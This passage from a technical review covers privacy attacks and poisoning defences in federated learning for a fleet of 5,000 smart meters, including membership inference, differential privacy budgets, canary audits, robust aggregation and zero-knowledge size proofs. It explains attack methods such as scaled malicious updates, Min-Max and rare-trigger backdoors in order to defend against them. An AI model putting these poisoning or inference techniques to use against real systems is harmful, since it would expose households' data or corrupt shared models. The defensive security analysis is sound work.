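LiRA looks weaker under realistic conditions. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and two colleagues (2026) retested it on models trained to avoid overfitting (fitting the training data much more closely than new data). On small colour images, standard precautions against overfitting cut the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a model pretrained on other images cut it to 0.5% and also made the classifier more accurate. On shopping records,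 with a fully connected network, the precautions cut the TPR from 4.5% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Many evaluations set the attack's threshold using the target model's training data, which a real attacker lacks. The retest set thresholds using only reference models. When 1% of candidates were members, about two thirds of those LiRA identified as members were correct for the image classifier trained with the standard precautions.

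### Experiments on electricity meters and brain signals

Forecasting models leak far more when the attacker combines many records from the same source. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained models to predict the next 20 hours of electricity use from the previous 100. In each of five runs, they picked 100 Portuguese customers, trained on data from 20, and tested the attacks on those 20 and another 20. They also used electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of brain activity. The table gives the best result of any attack on N-HiTS, a forecaster built from fully connected layers. A stronger attacker can train reference models on data from the people or meters under test, while a weaker one has only other people's data.

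| Target | Stronger attacker | Weaker attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One electricity record, at 0.1% FPR | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| All of one meter's records, with no false positives | 73% | 13% |
| One EEG record, at 0.1% FPR | 23% | 2.4% |
| All of one person's EEG records, with no false positives | 100% | 42% |

A utility that audits its own model can run the stronger attack, but an outsider usually cannot. Each run included only 20 non-members, too few for the absence of false positives to establish an FPR as low as 0.1%. The 73% figure also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

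Johansson and colleagues describe the electricity customers as households, but they kept only those who drew at least 50 kW on average. A home that uses 7.2 kWh a day averages 0.3 kW, so the customers were probably businesses or large buildings. Their consumption may be more or less distinctive than a home's.

Both kinds of attack became weaker as the number of customers grew, although the largest training set in that test included only 40 of them. A fleet of 5,000 should leak less, but the experiment cannot show how much less. Forecasting further ahead made individual records easier to identify.

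Jebreel and Sánchez suggest monitoring the ratio of test loss to training loss as a warning sign that takes little computation. The ratio was 71 for their overfitted image classifier and below 2 after the precautions. For the electricity forecaster, the equivalent ratio was only about 1.2, yet the stronger attacker identified most of the meters. A low ratio is therefore poor evidence that a model protects whole households.

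The evidence on wearables is more limited. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, cites an attack on federated activity recognition that was up to 92% accurate, but accuracy alone does not show whether the attacker could be confident about any one wearer.

### Inferring facts about a household

Property inference on a shared model usually yields only a statistic, such as the share of homes that charge a car overnight. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) considers this a limited privacy risk but makes an exception for federated learning when one participant's data concern only one or a few people, as a smart meter's do. Hiding individual updates may not help, since *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists an attack that infers participants' properties from the global model despite secure aggregation.

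The risk is clearest when each home has its own model. *A Blackbox Model Is All You Need to Breach Privacy* (Aly, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate forecaster on half-hourly readings from each of 4,233 Irish households. The attacker starts with random numbers, feeds each forecast back in as the next input and keeps the final output as the model's signature. A classifier trained on the signatures of other homes' models then learns to recognise eight household characteristics.

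The attack's success was measured by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random home with the characteristic above a random home without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Characteristic | From the model's answers | From the raw readings |
|---|---|---|
| Living alone | 81% | 86% |
| Having children | 77% | 83% |
| Main earner retired | 74% | 84% |
| Average of all eight | 71% | 77% |

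Car ownership was not among the eight, but the results still suggest that the personalised meter models Rahman and colleagues proposed need nearly as much protection as the readings.

An attacker can use membership inference on a shared model to test guesses about one home. If the attacker knows a home's readings for a day except the overnight ones, they can prepare one version of the day with car charging and one without, then test which looks more like a training record.

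### Attackers who increase the leak

A compromised device can make membership inference easier by poisoning the model during training. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, describe an attacker who trains on the target records with deliberately wrong labels. If an honest participant holds one of those records, their updates keep correcting the error, and the shared model still classifies the record correctly. Otherwise, the model tends to learn the wrong label.

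An update made only from wrong labels would stand out, so the attacker mixes in gradients from correctly labelled data. The attacker chooses these so that the angle between the false update and any honest one is no larger than the widest angle between two honest updates. A server that discards outliers may then discard an honest update instead.

The proposed defence, Angular Trimmed-mean, calculates the angle between every pair of updates, removes those with the largest average angle to the rest, and averages the remainder. On hospital records spread evenly across participants, the attacks had these accuracies:

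| How the server combines updates | Attacker only observes | Attacker poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% | 90% |
| Median of each weight | 58% | 91% |
| Angular Trimmed-mean | 60% | 80% |

These figures come from the round in which each attack did best, and a real attacker could not tell which round that was. With one attacker, the attack also weakened as the federation grew from 8 to 30 participants, so a single meter in a fleet of 5,000 would probably achieve little. The defence has a larger drawback for the fleet: it does not work with secure aggregation, because the server must see every update to measure the angles.

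A malicious server can also increase leakage. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2025) describes an attack in which the server repeatedly sends a target device a model built only from that device's own updates, so the model overfits the target's data. The attack raised the AUC of a simple loss test from 0.51 to 0.70 on handwritten digits and from 0.75 to 0.97 on medical images. The server needs the target's individual update, so secure aggregation blocks the attack unless the server first isolates the device.

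Devices can check for this manipulation by training on a few deliberately mislabelled examples. Other participants' updates should remove the resulting errors from a genuine shared model, so if the errors remain, the server may be returning the device's own model. The tests detected attacks on a single device within one or two rounds, with F1 scores up to 0.7, which is accurate enough for a warning but not for proof.

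### Training with clipping and noise

Precautions against overfitting reduce leakage without guaranteeing a limit. Differentially private training provides one by bounding each home's influence and hiding what remains under noise. One round for the meter fleet works as follows:

1. Each meter trains on its readings and calculates its update u, a list of 10,416 numbers.
2. The meter clips the update. It calculates the length ‖u‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and multiplies every entry by min(1, C / ‖u‖). No update is then longer than the clipping norm C.
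3. The system adds up the clipped updates.
4. It adds independent random noise with standard deviation s to every entry of the sum.
5. It divides by the number of meters, updates the model and records the privacy cost of the round.

Because of clipping, adding or removing one home changes the sum by at most C. The noise must be large compared with C but need not grow with the fleet, so larger fleets get more accurate averages for the same privacy protection.

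With C = 1 and s = 1, a clipped update that spreads its length evenly across its 10,416 entries has entries no larger than 1 / √10,416, or about 0.0098. Averaging over 50 meters leaves noise of 1 / 50 = 0.02 per weight, about twice that size. Averaging over 5,000 meters reduces the noise to 0.0002.

That looks like ample protection at almost no cost, but it ignores the number of rounds. Every round releases another result based on the same homes. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025), which applies differential privacy to hourly consumption totals, explains that privacy losses accumulate roughly additively across releases. For training with this kind of noise, a tighter method gives each round a cost of

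ρ = C² / (2s²)

adds up the costs of all the rounds in which a home takes part, and converts the total with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

With C = 1, s = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a single round has ρ = 0.5, which already gives ε ≈ 5.3. After 100 rounds, ρ is 50 and ε is about 98, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee.

### The limit that ε puts on membership inference

The definition of differential privacy leads directly to a limit on the attacker. Let D₁ be the training data with a certain home and D₂ the same data without it. Whatever the attack, there is a set S of models for which it answers "member". Then

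TPR = Pr(M(D₁) ∈ S)

FPR = Pr(M(D₂) ∈ S)

and the definition says that the first probability is at most e^ε times the second plus δ. Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the models for which the attack outputs "non-member" gives a second limit, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which matters when ε is large. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) combine the two limits in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* to show that TPR − FPR cannot exceed (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

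At an FPR of 1%, ε = 1 caps the TPR at about 2.7%. The same ε still allows an attack that does better than guessing, with a TPR of 73% and an FPR of 27%, but such an attack makes too many mistakes to support an accusation against one household. With ε = 8 and an FPR of 1%, the first formula gives a cap of 2,981%, which rules nothing out, and the second allows a TPR of 99.97%.

A large ε does not mean that an attack of that strength exists. Johansson and colleagues trained their electricity forecaster with a clipping norm of 10 and increasing noise. The strongest noise cut the TPR for single records from 7.1% to 3.3% at 0.1% FPR and increased the average forecast error by 19%. Clipping alone reduced the TPR to 5.7%. Results like these apply only to the attacks tested, whereas the limits from ε also cover attacks not yet invented.

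### Choosing the noise for 5,000 meters

Working backwards from ε shows how much noise the fleet needs. The table assumes that every meter takes part in all 100 rounds, with C = 1 and δ = 0.00001:

| ε after 100 rounds | Noise on the sum | Noise per weight after averaging | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 0.0098 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.0050 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 13 | 0.0026 | 55% |
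| 8 | 6.9 | 0.0014 | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, the noise in each round is as large as a typical update can be. Training might still work, because noise partly cancels over many rounds while updates in a consistent direction add up. At ε = 2, the noise is half as large and the cap is still low, so ε = 2 would be a sensible first setting to test for forecast accuracy.

The utility can improve the trade-off in several ways. Training for 25 rounds instead of 100 halves the noise needed for the same ε. A smaller network spreads the same update over fewer weights, which makes each entry larger relative to the noise. Starting from a model pretrained on public data can reduce the number of rounds needed.

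Splitting the fleet into groups makes the trade-off worse if the utility sees the 50 group sums, because each sum then needs the full noise. At ε = 1, the average over all 5,000 meters has noise of 49 × √50 / 5,000 = 0.069 per weight, seven times the size of a typical update. It would be better to combine the groups inside a trusted execution environment and release a single noisy total.

The noise must come from somewhere other than the utility's server if it is also to protect homes from the utility. The committee in Google's one-message protocol could add it. Alternatively, each of the 5,000 meters could add a small share before secure aggregation, but the total noise would be too low if meters dropped out or cheated.

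### What counts as one record

The privacy guarantees calculated above cover everything a meter contributes, because each meter clips its whole update. Many training programs instead clip the gradient of each example, which protects only one example at a time. If the examples are overlapping windows of 96 half-hourly readings, starting half an hour apart, one reading appears in up to 96 examples, and a year of data yields more than 17,000 examples. An ε of 1 per example could then mean an ε of 96 for one reading, and far more for the household.

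Device-level protection also accounts for the strong resemblance between days in the same home, since they all belong to one protected unit, but not for resemblance between homes. Humphries and colleagues show that differential privacy's limits on membership inference fail when members resemble one another and differ from non-members. In an extreme test, they used a clustering algorithm to separate members from non-members, and the attacks could then identify members perfectly even with differentially private training. They also tested more natural cases, such as a training set drawn from a single hospital or region.

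Differential privacy worked as designed in these tests. It limits what one record adds to the model, but the other members' records had already revealed what the group was like. A forecaster trained only on homes with heat pumps will forecast heat-pump homes more accurately than other homes, and an attacker can use that difference to guess which homes belong to the programme.

*Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) lists several other definitions of privacy that account for such relationships, including Pufferfish privacy, but they depend on assumptions about how the data arise. *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that attackers can combine related readings across sources and time, but also finds that stronger links between sequences can sometimes reduce the worst-case leak.

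A utility can at least make the household the protected unit. If a home has an electricity meter, a gas meter and a car charger in the system, the three should share one clipping limit and one privacy account.

### Auditing with planted homes

A proof of differential privacy applies to the algorithm as specified, but the software that implements it may clip the wrong quantity, reuse random numbers or add too little noise. Auditors look for such faults by planting artificial records, often called canaries, in the training data and testing whether an attack can detect them.

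The meter forecaster is small enough to train 1,000 times in simulation. The auditor invents a home with an extreme pattern, such as heavy use at four in the morning, so that its update reaches the clipping norm and points in an unusual direction. The auditor includes it in 500 of the runs, fixes the attack's threshold in advance using separate runs, and counts the "member" answers. Rearranging the bound gives

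ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the attack detects the home in 60 of the 500 runs that included it and wrongly reports it in 5 of the 500 that didn't. The TPR is then 12% and the FPR 1%, which suggests an ε of at least 2.5. Chance could have made the attack look better than it is, so the auditor should use the low end of the plausible range for the TPR (9.3%) and the high end for the FPR (2.3%). This gives a lower limit on ε of about 1.4. If the developer promised ε = 1, the system very probably doesn't meet that guarantee.

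If the developer promised ε = 8, the result is consistent with that promise but does not confirm it, because a better attack might have detected the home more often. The number of runs also limits what an audit can show. Even a perfect attack, with 500 detections and no false alarms, would show only that ε is at least 4.9.

The planted data must cover the same unit as the privacy guarantee. Planting one unusual day tests a guarantee for a single day, so a device-level audit has to plant a whole meter's data. Simulations do not test the live system, so the utility should also enroll a few artificial meters there through the normal process.

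Carlini and colleagues note that planting records requires changing the training process, which is why most auditors only run membership inference on the finished model. This requires fewer resources but is less reliable for individual homes. Jebreel and Sánchez found that at very low false-positive rates, the set of records LiRA flags as vulnerable varies considerably between training runs, although rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable. A home that one test fails to flag may therefore still be at risk.

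### Privacy budgets in current systems

NIST's Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), is useful for comparing developers' promises. It describes a guarantee as depending on ε, the protected unit, who can see the data before noise is added, and the security of the implementation. A utility can therefore ask a supplier whether ε covers a single reading or a whole household, whether it covers one round or all of training, and who adds the noise.

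Published values of ε vary widely. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Google had trained more than thirty language models for its Gboard keyboard with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. At a 1% false positive rate, the lowest ε caps an attack's true positive rate at 2.7%, while the highest permits almost perfect detection. For an earlier group of these models, *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that clips the updates, combines them with secure aggregation and adds noise to the global update. The privacy guarantee holds only if Google's server adds the noise as specified.

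Newer systems reduce the need for that trust. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google counts the topics of recordings made with its Recorder app. A language model sorts the transcripts inside a trusted execution environment, and attested code adds noise to the counts with ε = 1 per user. Counts need much less noise than model training does. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes how Google applies the same kind of hardware to training. In a live test on Gboard, an English model trained this way matched the production model on key usability measures while using one third of the privacy budget.

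These results come from phones, and Google can draw on far more phones than a utility has meters. A utility with 5,000 meters could narrow the gap by training jointly with other utilities. With 50,000 meters, ε = 1 would leave noise of about 0.001 per weight, which is less than the noise with 5,000 meters at ε = 8.

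## Limiting poisoned updates from compromised devices

Clipping and noise limit what the shared model reveals about a home, but an attacker who controls the home's meter can still send false updates that corrupt the forecasts. Secure aggregation keeps the utility from finding out which meter sent them.

### How one device can replace the model

In data poisoning, the attacker falsifies the training data and lets the training program run normally. A compromised meter might swap its day and night readings, which would pull the shared forecaster towards predicting demand at the wrong hours. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, so it need not correspond to any data.

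Untargeted poisoning makes the model worse for everyone, so the utility would eventually notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes forecasts only when the input contains a trigger. For example, three hours of readings that alternate between 0 and 1 kWh could make the forecaster predict no demand for the next day. A trigger can also be a natural feature, such as the colour of a car in a picture.

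Model poisoning is powerful because a plain average puts no limit on what one member contributes. Suppose the server averages 100 updates and the attacker wants to move the shared model by a vector t. The attacker sends 100t, and the average becomes

(100t + sum of the 99 honest updates) / 100 = t + (sum of the honest updates) / 100

Late in training, honest updates are small and partly cancel, so the new model is almost exactly the one the attacker chose. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors this way with one device in a single round. The attacker multiplied its update by 30 for a model trained on handwritten digits, with 30 devices per round, and by 100 for one trained on small colour pictures, with 40 devices per round.

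If every update is clipped to length 1, one compromised device in 100 can shift the average by at most 0.01. The limit is the same for 50 compromised meters in the whole fleet of 5,000. Over 100 rounds, these shifts can still add up to a length of 1 if honest updates do not counteract them. Differential privacy noise would not reliably prevent this. At ε = 2, the noise in any one direction is about 0.005 per round and grows to only about 0.05 over 100 rounds, because random errors partly cancel, while the attacker can push in the same direction every round.

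### The conflict between inspection and privacy

Because secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, each meter has to clip its own, and a compromised meter can skip this step.

Some designs depend heavily on seeing individual updates. *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators* (Röder, Babu and Schleif, 2026) describes one in which several organisations train a shared cyberattack detector on their own network traffic. Each organisation adds a training step on traffic that matches known signs of an attack, such as the address of a hijacked machine. The server then compares the directions of the updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Organisations whose updates point in the same direction have probably been targeted by the same attackers.

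In a test with ten simulated organisations and 13 botnets, the server's groupings scored up to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true groupings and 0 is chance. Secure aggregation would hide the updates the server compares, and Röder and colleagues call it "structurally incompatible" with the visibility their method needs.

Their system assumes honest participants, so it does not defend against poisoning, but many poisoning defences also compare updates and face the same obstacle. The test also shows that inspecting updates can expose private information. Ordinary federated averaging, without the extra training step, reached the same peak of 0.97, so even normal updates revealed which organisations had encountered the same botnets. The effect was weaker and much less consistent on a second dataset, where both methods peaked at 0.58.

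Other protocols protect against a dishonest server but do not address poisoning. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) lets devices check that the server added up their updates correctly, but assumes that the updates themselves are honest.

### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and trust scores

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of a minority. Three common rules work as follows:

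- The median takes the middle value for each weight.
- The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, where f is the number of bad devices the designer wants to tolerate.
- Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of devices. It keeps only the update with the smallest total.

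Suppose four honest meters send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for some weight, an average of 0.3, and a fifth meter is compromised. With f = 1, the results are:

| Compromised meter sends | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.24 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All three rules withstand the crude attack, but the subtle attack moves their results further from 0.3 than it moves the plain average. The trimmed mean discards both the false 0.05 and the honest 0.6. The Trim attack exploits this across all the weights by sending values near or just beyond the edge of the honest range.

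Krum compares whole updates, so an attacker has to stay close to the honest ones. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, describe the Min-Max attack, which sends

false update = average of the honest updates + γ · p

where p is a harmful direction. The attacker chooses the largest γ that keeps the false update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A related attack, Min-Sum, limits the sum of the distances instead. Both assume that the attacker knows the honest updates, but someone with 50 compromised meters could estimate them from those meters' real readings. Colluding meters can also send nearly identical updates, which gives each of them close neighbours and so a better Krum score.

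FLTrust, a method based on trust scores, requires the server to have a small, clean dataset. The server trains on it to get a reference update u₀ and gives each device's update uᵢ the weight

wᵢ = max(0, cosine similarity of uᵢ and u₀)

It then rescales every update to the length of u₀ and takes the weighted average. Multiplying an update by 100 therefore gives an attacker no extra influence, and an update that points away from u₀ gets a weight of zero. An attacker can adapt by mixing the harmful direction with the trusted one. A false update at 45 degrees to u₀ gets a weight of 0.71, which leaves its harmful part half as long as u₀. The utility would also need readings from volunteers for the clean dataset, and their homes might not resemble the rest of the fleet.

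Liao and colleagues describe two methods that combine several of these ideas. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then applies a form of trimmed mean, while FLAME groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise.

### When honest devices look malicious

The honest 0.6 in the example might come from a home with a heat pump. If only three homes in a group of 100 have one, a trimmed mean with f = 5 could keep discarding their most distinctive values, and the forecaster would learn little about heat pumps. The rule discards ten of the 100 values for every weight even when no device is compromised, so raising f to tolerate more attackers also discards more values from honest homes. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that uneven data makes poisoning easier, because attackers can exploit the differences between honest updates.

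Uneven data can also cause failures that look like poisoning. Villegas-Ch (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, trained a detector of abnormal device behaviour on data from industrial, general IoT and medical devices. Recall, the share of real anomalies that the detector flagged, was 0.993 when one computer had all the data and 0.530 with federated averaging. For medical devices it was 0.290. The study did not test poisoned updates.

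The federated detector still ranked anomalies above normal behaviour almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. This suggests that many anomalies scored too low to reach the alarm threshold. If so, separate thresholds for each device type might recover some of the lost recall. An operator who mistook the drop in recall for an attack and began discarding unusual updates could make the detector even worse for the medical devices.

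### Comparing groups instead of homes

A utility that receives 50 group totals can apply a robust rule to them without seeing any single home's update. Averages over 100 homes also vary less than individual homes' updates, so a few unusual homes stand out less.

The median works only if most groups contain no compromised meters. With 50 compromised meters spread at random, most of the 50 groups contain at least one, so the attacker could control the median. If the utility used 100 groups of 50 meters, only about 39 would contain a compromised meter, and the median would usually withstand the attack. Each home would then share its total with 49 others instead of 99, which makes it easier to extract individual readings.

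Comparing groups also means releasing a separate total for each group, and these totals need much more noise for the same ε. Code in a trusted execution environment can avoid releasing them by comparing the totals internally and releasing only the result.

### What a size limit stops

A limit on the length of each update does not require any comparison between homes. An unusual home still counts, although its influence is capped. Against a limit, Lycklama and colleagues tested three attackers who knew about it:

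- One returned its update to the permitted size after every training step.
- Another, Neurotoxin, changed only the weights that honest devices rarely change.
- The third, Anticipate, simulated later rounds to find an update that would survive them.

A suitable limit stopped all three from planting a backdoor in a single round. The right value depends on the model. For handwritten digits, a limit of 1.0 also stopped an attacker who took part in every round from planting a backdoor on common inputs, while 10 was too loose and 0.1 slowed training. Updates from uncompromised devices shrink as training progresses, so a fixed limit gradually becomes looser relative to them. The researchers recommend setting the limit at 1.5 times the median update length that devices report. A minority of false reports has little effect on the median, but the server learns the length of each update.

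The limit becomes less effective as the share of attackers grows. In the digit task, a backdoor on common inputs almost never worked when attackers made up at most 6.6% of the devices in a round, but it worked more than half the time when they made up 26.7%. With that many attackers, each one hardly needs to exaggerate its updates.

### Why a small update can still carry a backdoor

The results also depend on how common the targeted inputs are. In the digit test, the common target was an ordinary 7, which the backdoor turned into a 1, and the rare one was a 7 written in the European style. For colour pictures, the targets were green cars and the planes of one airline. One attacker per round, or about 3% of the devices, achieved the following:

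| Target | One round, no limit | One round, with limit | Every round, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | Works but fades within a few rounds | Fails | Works less than 10% of the time |
| Rare inputs | Works and, for digits, lasts at least 200 rounds | Fails | Works half the time after 75 rounds for digits and 500 for colour pictures |

Honest devices have plenty of ordinary sevens, so their updates keep correcting a backdoor that targets those images. Few honest devices have the rare kind, so the attacker's small changes to the model accumulate. An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding an artificial pattern, which raised the success rate by more than 85 percentage points for digits and more than 25 for colour pictures. The alternating readings that trigger the backdoor in the meter example would be similarly rare in real homes.

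Data poisoning also planted backdoors on rare inputs. The attacker only has to falsify the data and can otherwise follow the protocol, so checking the training program or the size of the update would not reveal the attack. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a size limit cannot prevent such attacks without also stopping the model from learning about rare inputs.

In 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that the danger of poisoning had been overstated for large commercial systems. They found that simple defences were usually enough against untargeted attacks when the attacker controlled a realistic, very small share of the devices. Later results on rare inputs are less reassuring, but Lycklama and colleagues also consider persistent attacks unlikely when a system has so many phones that the server seldom picks the same one twice.

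That reasoning does not apply to 5,000 meters that take part in every round, because any compromised meter is a persistent attacker. In a huge phone system, controlling 1% of the devices could mean compromising hundreds of thousands of phones, but here it takes only 50 meters. That is still a smaller share than the attacker had in the digit test, so 100 rounds may be too few to plant a backdoor. The backdoor experiments used only images, so their results cannot establish whether 100 rounds would be enough for a forecaster.

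### Proving the size of a hidden update

A meter can prove that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, does this with commitments. A commitment fixes a value w without disclosing it, much like a sealed envelope, and has the form

c = g^w · h^r

where g and h are public and r is a random mask. Nobody can work out w from c without knowing r, and the meter cannot later claim to have committed to a different value. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum, because g^w₁ · g^w₂ = g^(w₁ + w₂). One round works as follows:

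1. The server announces the limit B.
2. Each meter sends a commitment to every entry of its update, with masks that the secure aggregation protocol can later remove from the total.
3. The meter attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that every entry lies within a permitted range and that the squares of the entries add up to less than B².
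4. The server checks the proofs and discards any update that fails. It multiplies the remaining commitments together and removes the combined mask to obtain the sum.

The range check in step 3 stops a compromised device from using modular arithmetic to make a huge update appear to have zero length. For example, if numbers wrap round at 1,000, an entry of 100 has a square of 10,000, which is 0 modulo 1,000.

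For an update with 262,000 entries, creating the proof took 157 seconds on a powerful computer and 514 seconds on one with two virtual processors and 2 GB of memory. Each device uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update. Proof time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of entries, so the meter network's 10,416 weights would need about 20 seconds of computation on the smaller computer and a 3 MB upload. A meter is slower than either computer, and sending 3 MB over a one-kilobit-per-second radio link would take almost seven hours.

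If the limit applies to each entry separately, the server can save time by checking a random sample of entries, which it picks only after the meters have committed to their values. This cut the proof time on the powerful computer from 154 to 9 seconds. The researchers assumed that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its entries, and they accepted a one in 100 million chance of missing it. Under the same assumptions, sampling helps a small model less. In the meter network, 0.5% is only 52 weights, so the server would have to check about 3,100 of the 10,416 weights to keep the chance of missing all 52 that low.

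RoFL also abandons the whole round if the masks do not add up correctly. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that RoFL can detect malformed updates but not remove them, so a single compromised device could keep blocking training.

### Letting the devices check one another

EIFFeL, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed to avoid this problem, uses the other devices as checkers:

1. Each device splits its update, and a proof that the update follows the rules, into one share per device. If the designer expects at most m malicious devices, the threshold for rebuilding the secret is m + 1 shares.
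2. The devices check that the shares they received are valid and report any that are not.
3. The server announces a random number. Each device uses it to reduce its share of every proof to a short summary.
4. The server combines the summaries with an error-correcting code, which gives the right answer even if up to m devices lie or stay silent. It then publishes a list of rejected updates.
5. Each device adds up its shares of the accepted updates, and the server rebuilds the total from these sums.

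The system works if fewer than about a third of the devices are malicious. It can enforce any fixed rule about a single update, such as a size limit or a minimum similarity to a reference, but it cannot run Krum or a median, which compare updates with one another. In tests on three simpler image datasets with 5% or 10% of the devices malicious, it matched the accuracy of the same checks on unprotected updates. On small colour images, accuracy fell by about 7% because the researchers had compressed updates of 273,000 entries to 10,000.

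With 100 devices, ten of them malicious, and 10,000 entries per update, sharing everything with everyone required about 11 seconds of computing and 132 MB of data per device in each round. The meter network is slightly larger and would need about 137 MB, which would take almost 13 days to send over the one-kilobit link. Planning for fewer malicious devices reduces the computing and data needed, but it would leave a group exposed if a flaw in one gateway affected many of its meters.

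Proofs can also cover the direction of an update. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) has each device prove that its model is close to a reference model in both distance and cosine similarity. The server trains the reference model on its own clean data, so this check might reject updates from unusual homes, as FLTrust might.

### Moving the work to several servers

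Newer designs reduce the burden on devices by using more than one server. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. ACORN keeps a single server and supplements secure aggregation with checks on the updates. ELSA divides the work between two servers and enforces a size limit.

PRoVeFL, their own system, can also run the rules that compare updates. The servers jointly create an encryption key, which works only if they all cooperate, and a random multiplier r that none of them knows. Each device encrypts its update, multiplied by r, and sends a different part to each server. The servers calculate differences or distances on the encrypted values and decrypt only those results. If r is 7, a difference of 0.1 between two meters appears as 0.7. Multiplying by r keeps the values in the same order, so the servers can still sort them for a trimmed mean or find the smallest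 distance for Krum. The servers check one another's calculations against commitments from the devices, and an honest server stops if it finds a mismatch.

The table gives the cost per device and round:

| System | What it checks | Whom it relies on | Entries | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Size | A server that follows the protocol | 262,000 | 514 s | 75 MB |
| EIFFeL | Any fixed rule for one update | More than two thirds of the devices | 10,000 | 11 s | 132 MB |
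| ELSA | Size | Two servers that do not collude | 100,000 | 7.1 s | 52 MB |
| PRoVeFL | Size, median-like rules, Krum, trust scores | At least one honest server | 100,000 | 0.18 s | 10 MB |

The figures for ELSA and PRoVeFL come from Kasyap and colleagues, who limited each entry of an update separately and ran everything on a machine with 112 logical processors, so a meter would take much longer. Their comparison is also unfavourable to the older RoFL. They report 2,229 seconds per round for RoFL on a model with 273,000 weights, which is close to the figure for its unoptimised version. Lycklama and colleagues reported 131 seconds for the version with sampling.

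PRoVeFL has a more serious problem with privacy. Its published commitments have the form g^u, without the random mask that RoFL includes. An entry stored in four bytes has only about 4 billion possible values, so anyone could calculate g^v for each possible v and look for a match. RoFL's server uses a similar search to read its final totals and recovers 262,000 of them in 0.39 seconds. Without a mask, PRoVeFL's commitments could expose the updates that the encryption hides. The servers also learn the relative distances between devices' updates, which a plain sum would not reveal.

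The evidence that PRoVeFL stops backdoors is weak too. With up to 40% of the devices malicious, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust all kept accuracy on small colour pictures close to the 90% they reached without an attack. This is a good result against the Trim attack, which is designed to lower accuracy, but it cannot show whether a backdoor worked, because backdoors are designed to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

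### A poisoning test for the meter fleet

The utility can test its defences in simulation with real or realistic readings:

1. Train without any attacker, once with the plain average and once with the planned defence. Compare the forecast errors separately for heat-pump homes, homes with electric cars and other small groups, since an overall average would hide a large loss for a few homes.
2. Have one meter multiply its update by 100. The system should reject the update and still complete the round.
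3. Have 50 meters push towards a backdoor with a rare trigger in every round, using updates just within the size limit. Measure the forecast error on inputs with the trigger separately from the ordinary error.
4. Repeat the third test with falsified readings and an unmodified training program.
5. Place all 50 meters in the same group, then increase their number until the defence fails.

The attacker in these tests should know the defence and adapt to it. If the backdoor works in the third or fourth test, a better proof of size will not help, because the updates were already within the limit. The utility could try a tighter limit or fewer rounds, or change how it uses the total. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point to defences that need only the total or the finished model, so they work with secure aggregation. One applies only the largest entries of the total and sets the rest to zero. Another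 trains several models on random subsets of the devices and takes a majority vote. A forecaster could use the median forecast instead of a vote, as long as most of the models were trained without compromised meters.

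## Limiting false reports under local differential privacy

Operators often want only a simple statistic from their devices, such as how many homes charge a car overnight. Local differential privacy suits this task because adding noise on the device takes little computation, as Zaman and colleagues note. But the noise makes false reports hard to recognise, and the collector's correction for it gives each false report extra weight.

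### Randomised response and its correction

Suppose the utility asks all 5,000 meters a yes-or-no question, and the true answer is "yes" for 10% of homes. Under randomised response, each meter reports the true answer with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. If t is the true share of "yes" homes, the expected share of "yes" reports is

y = p · t + (1 − p) · (1 − t)

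Solving for t gives the estimator:

estimate = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

At ε = 1, p is 0.731. The utility can expect about 31.5% of the reports to be "yes" and corrects this share to (0.315 − 0.269) / 0.462 = 0.10.

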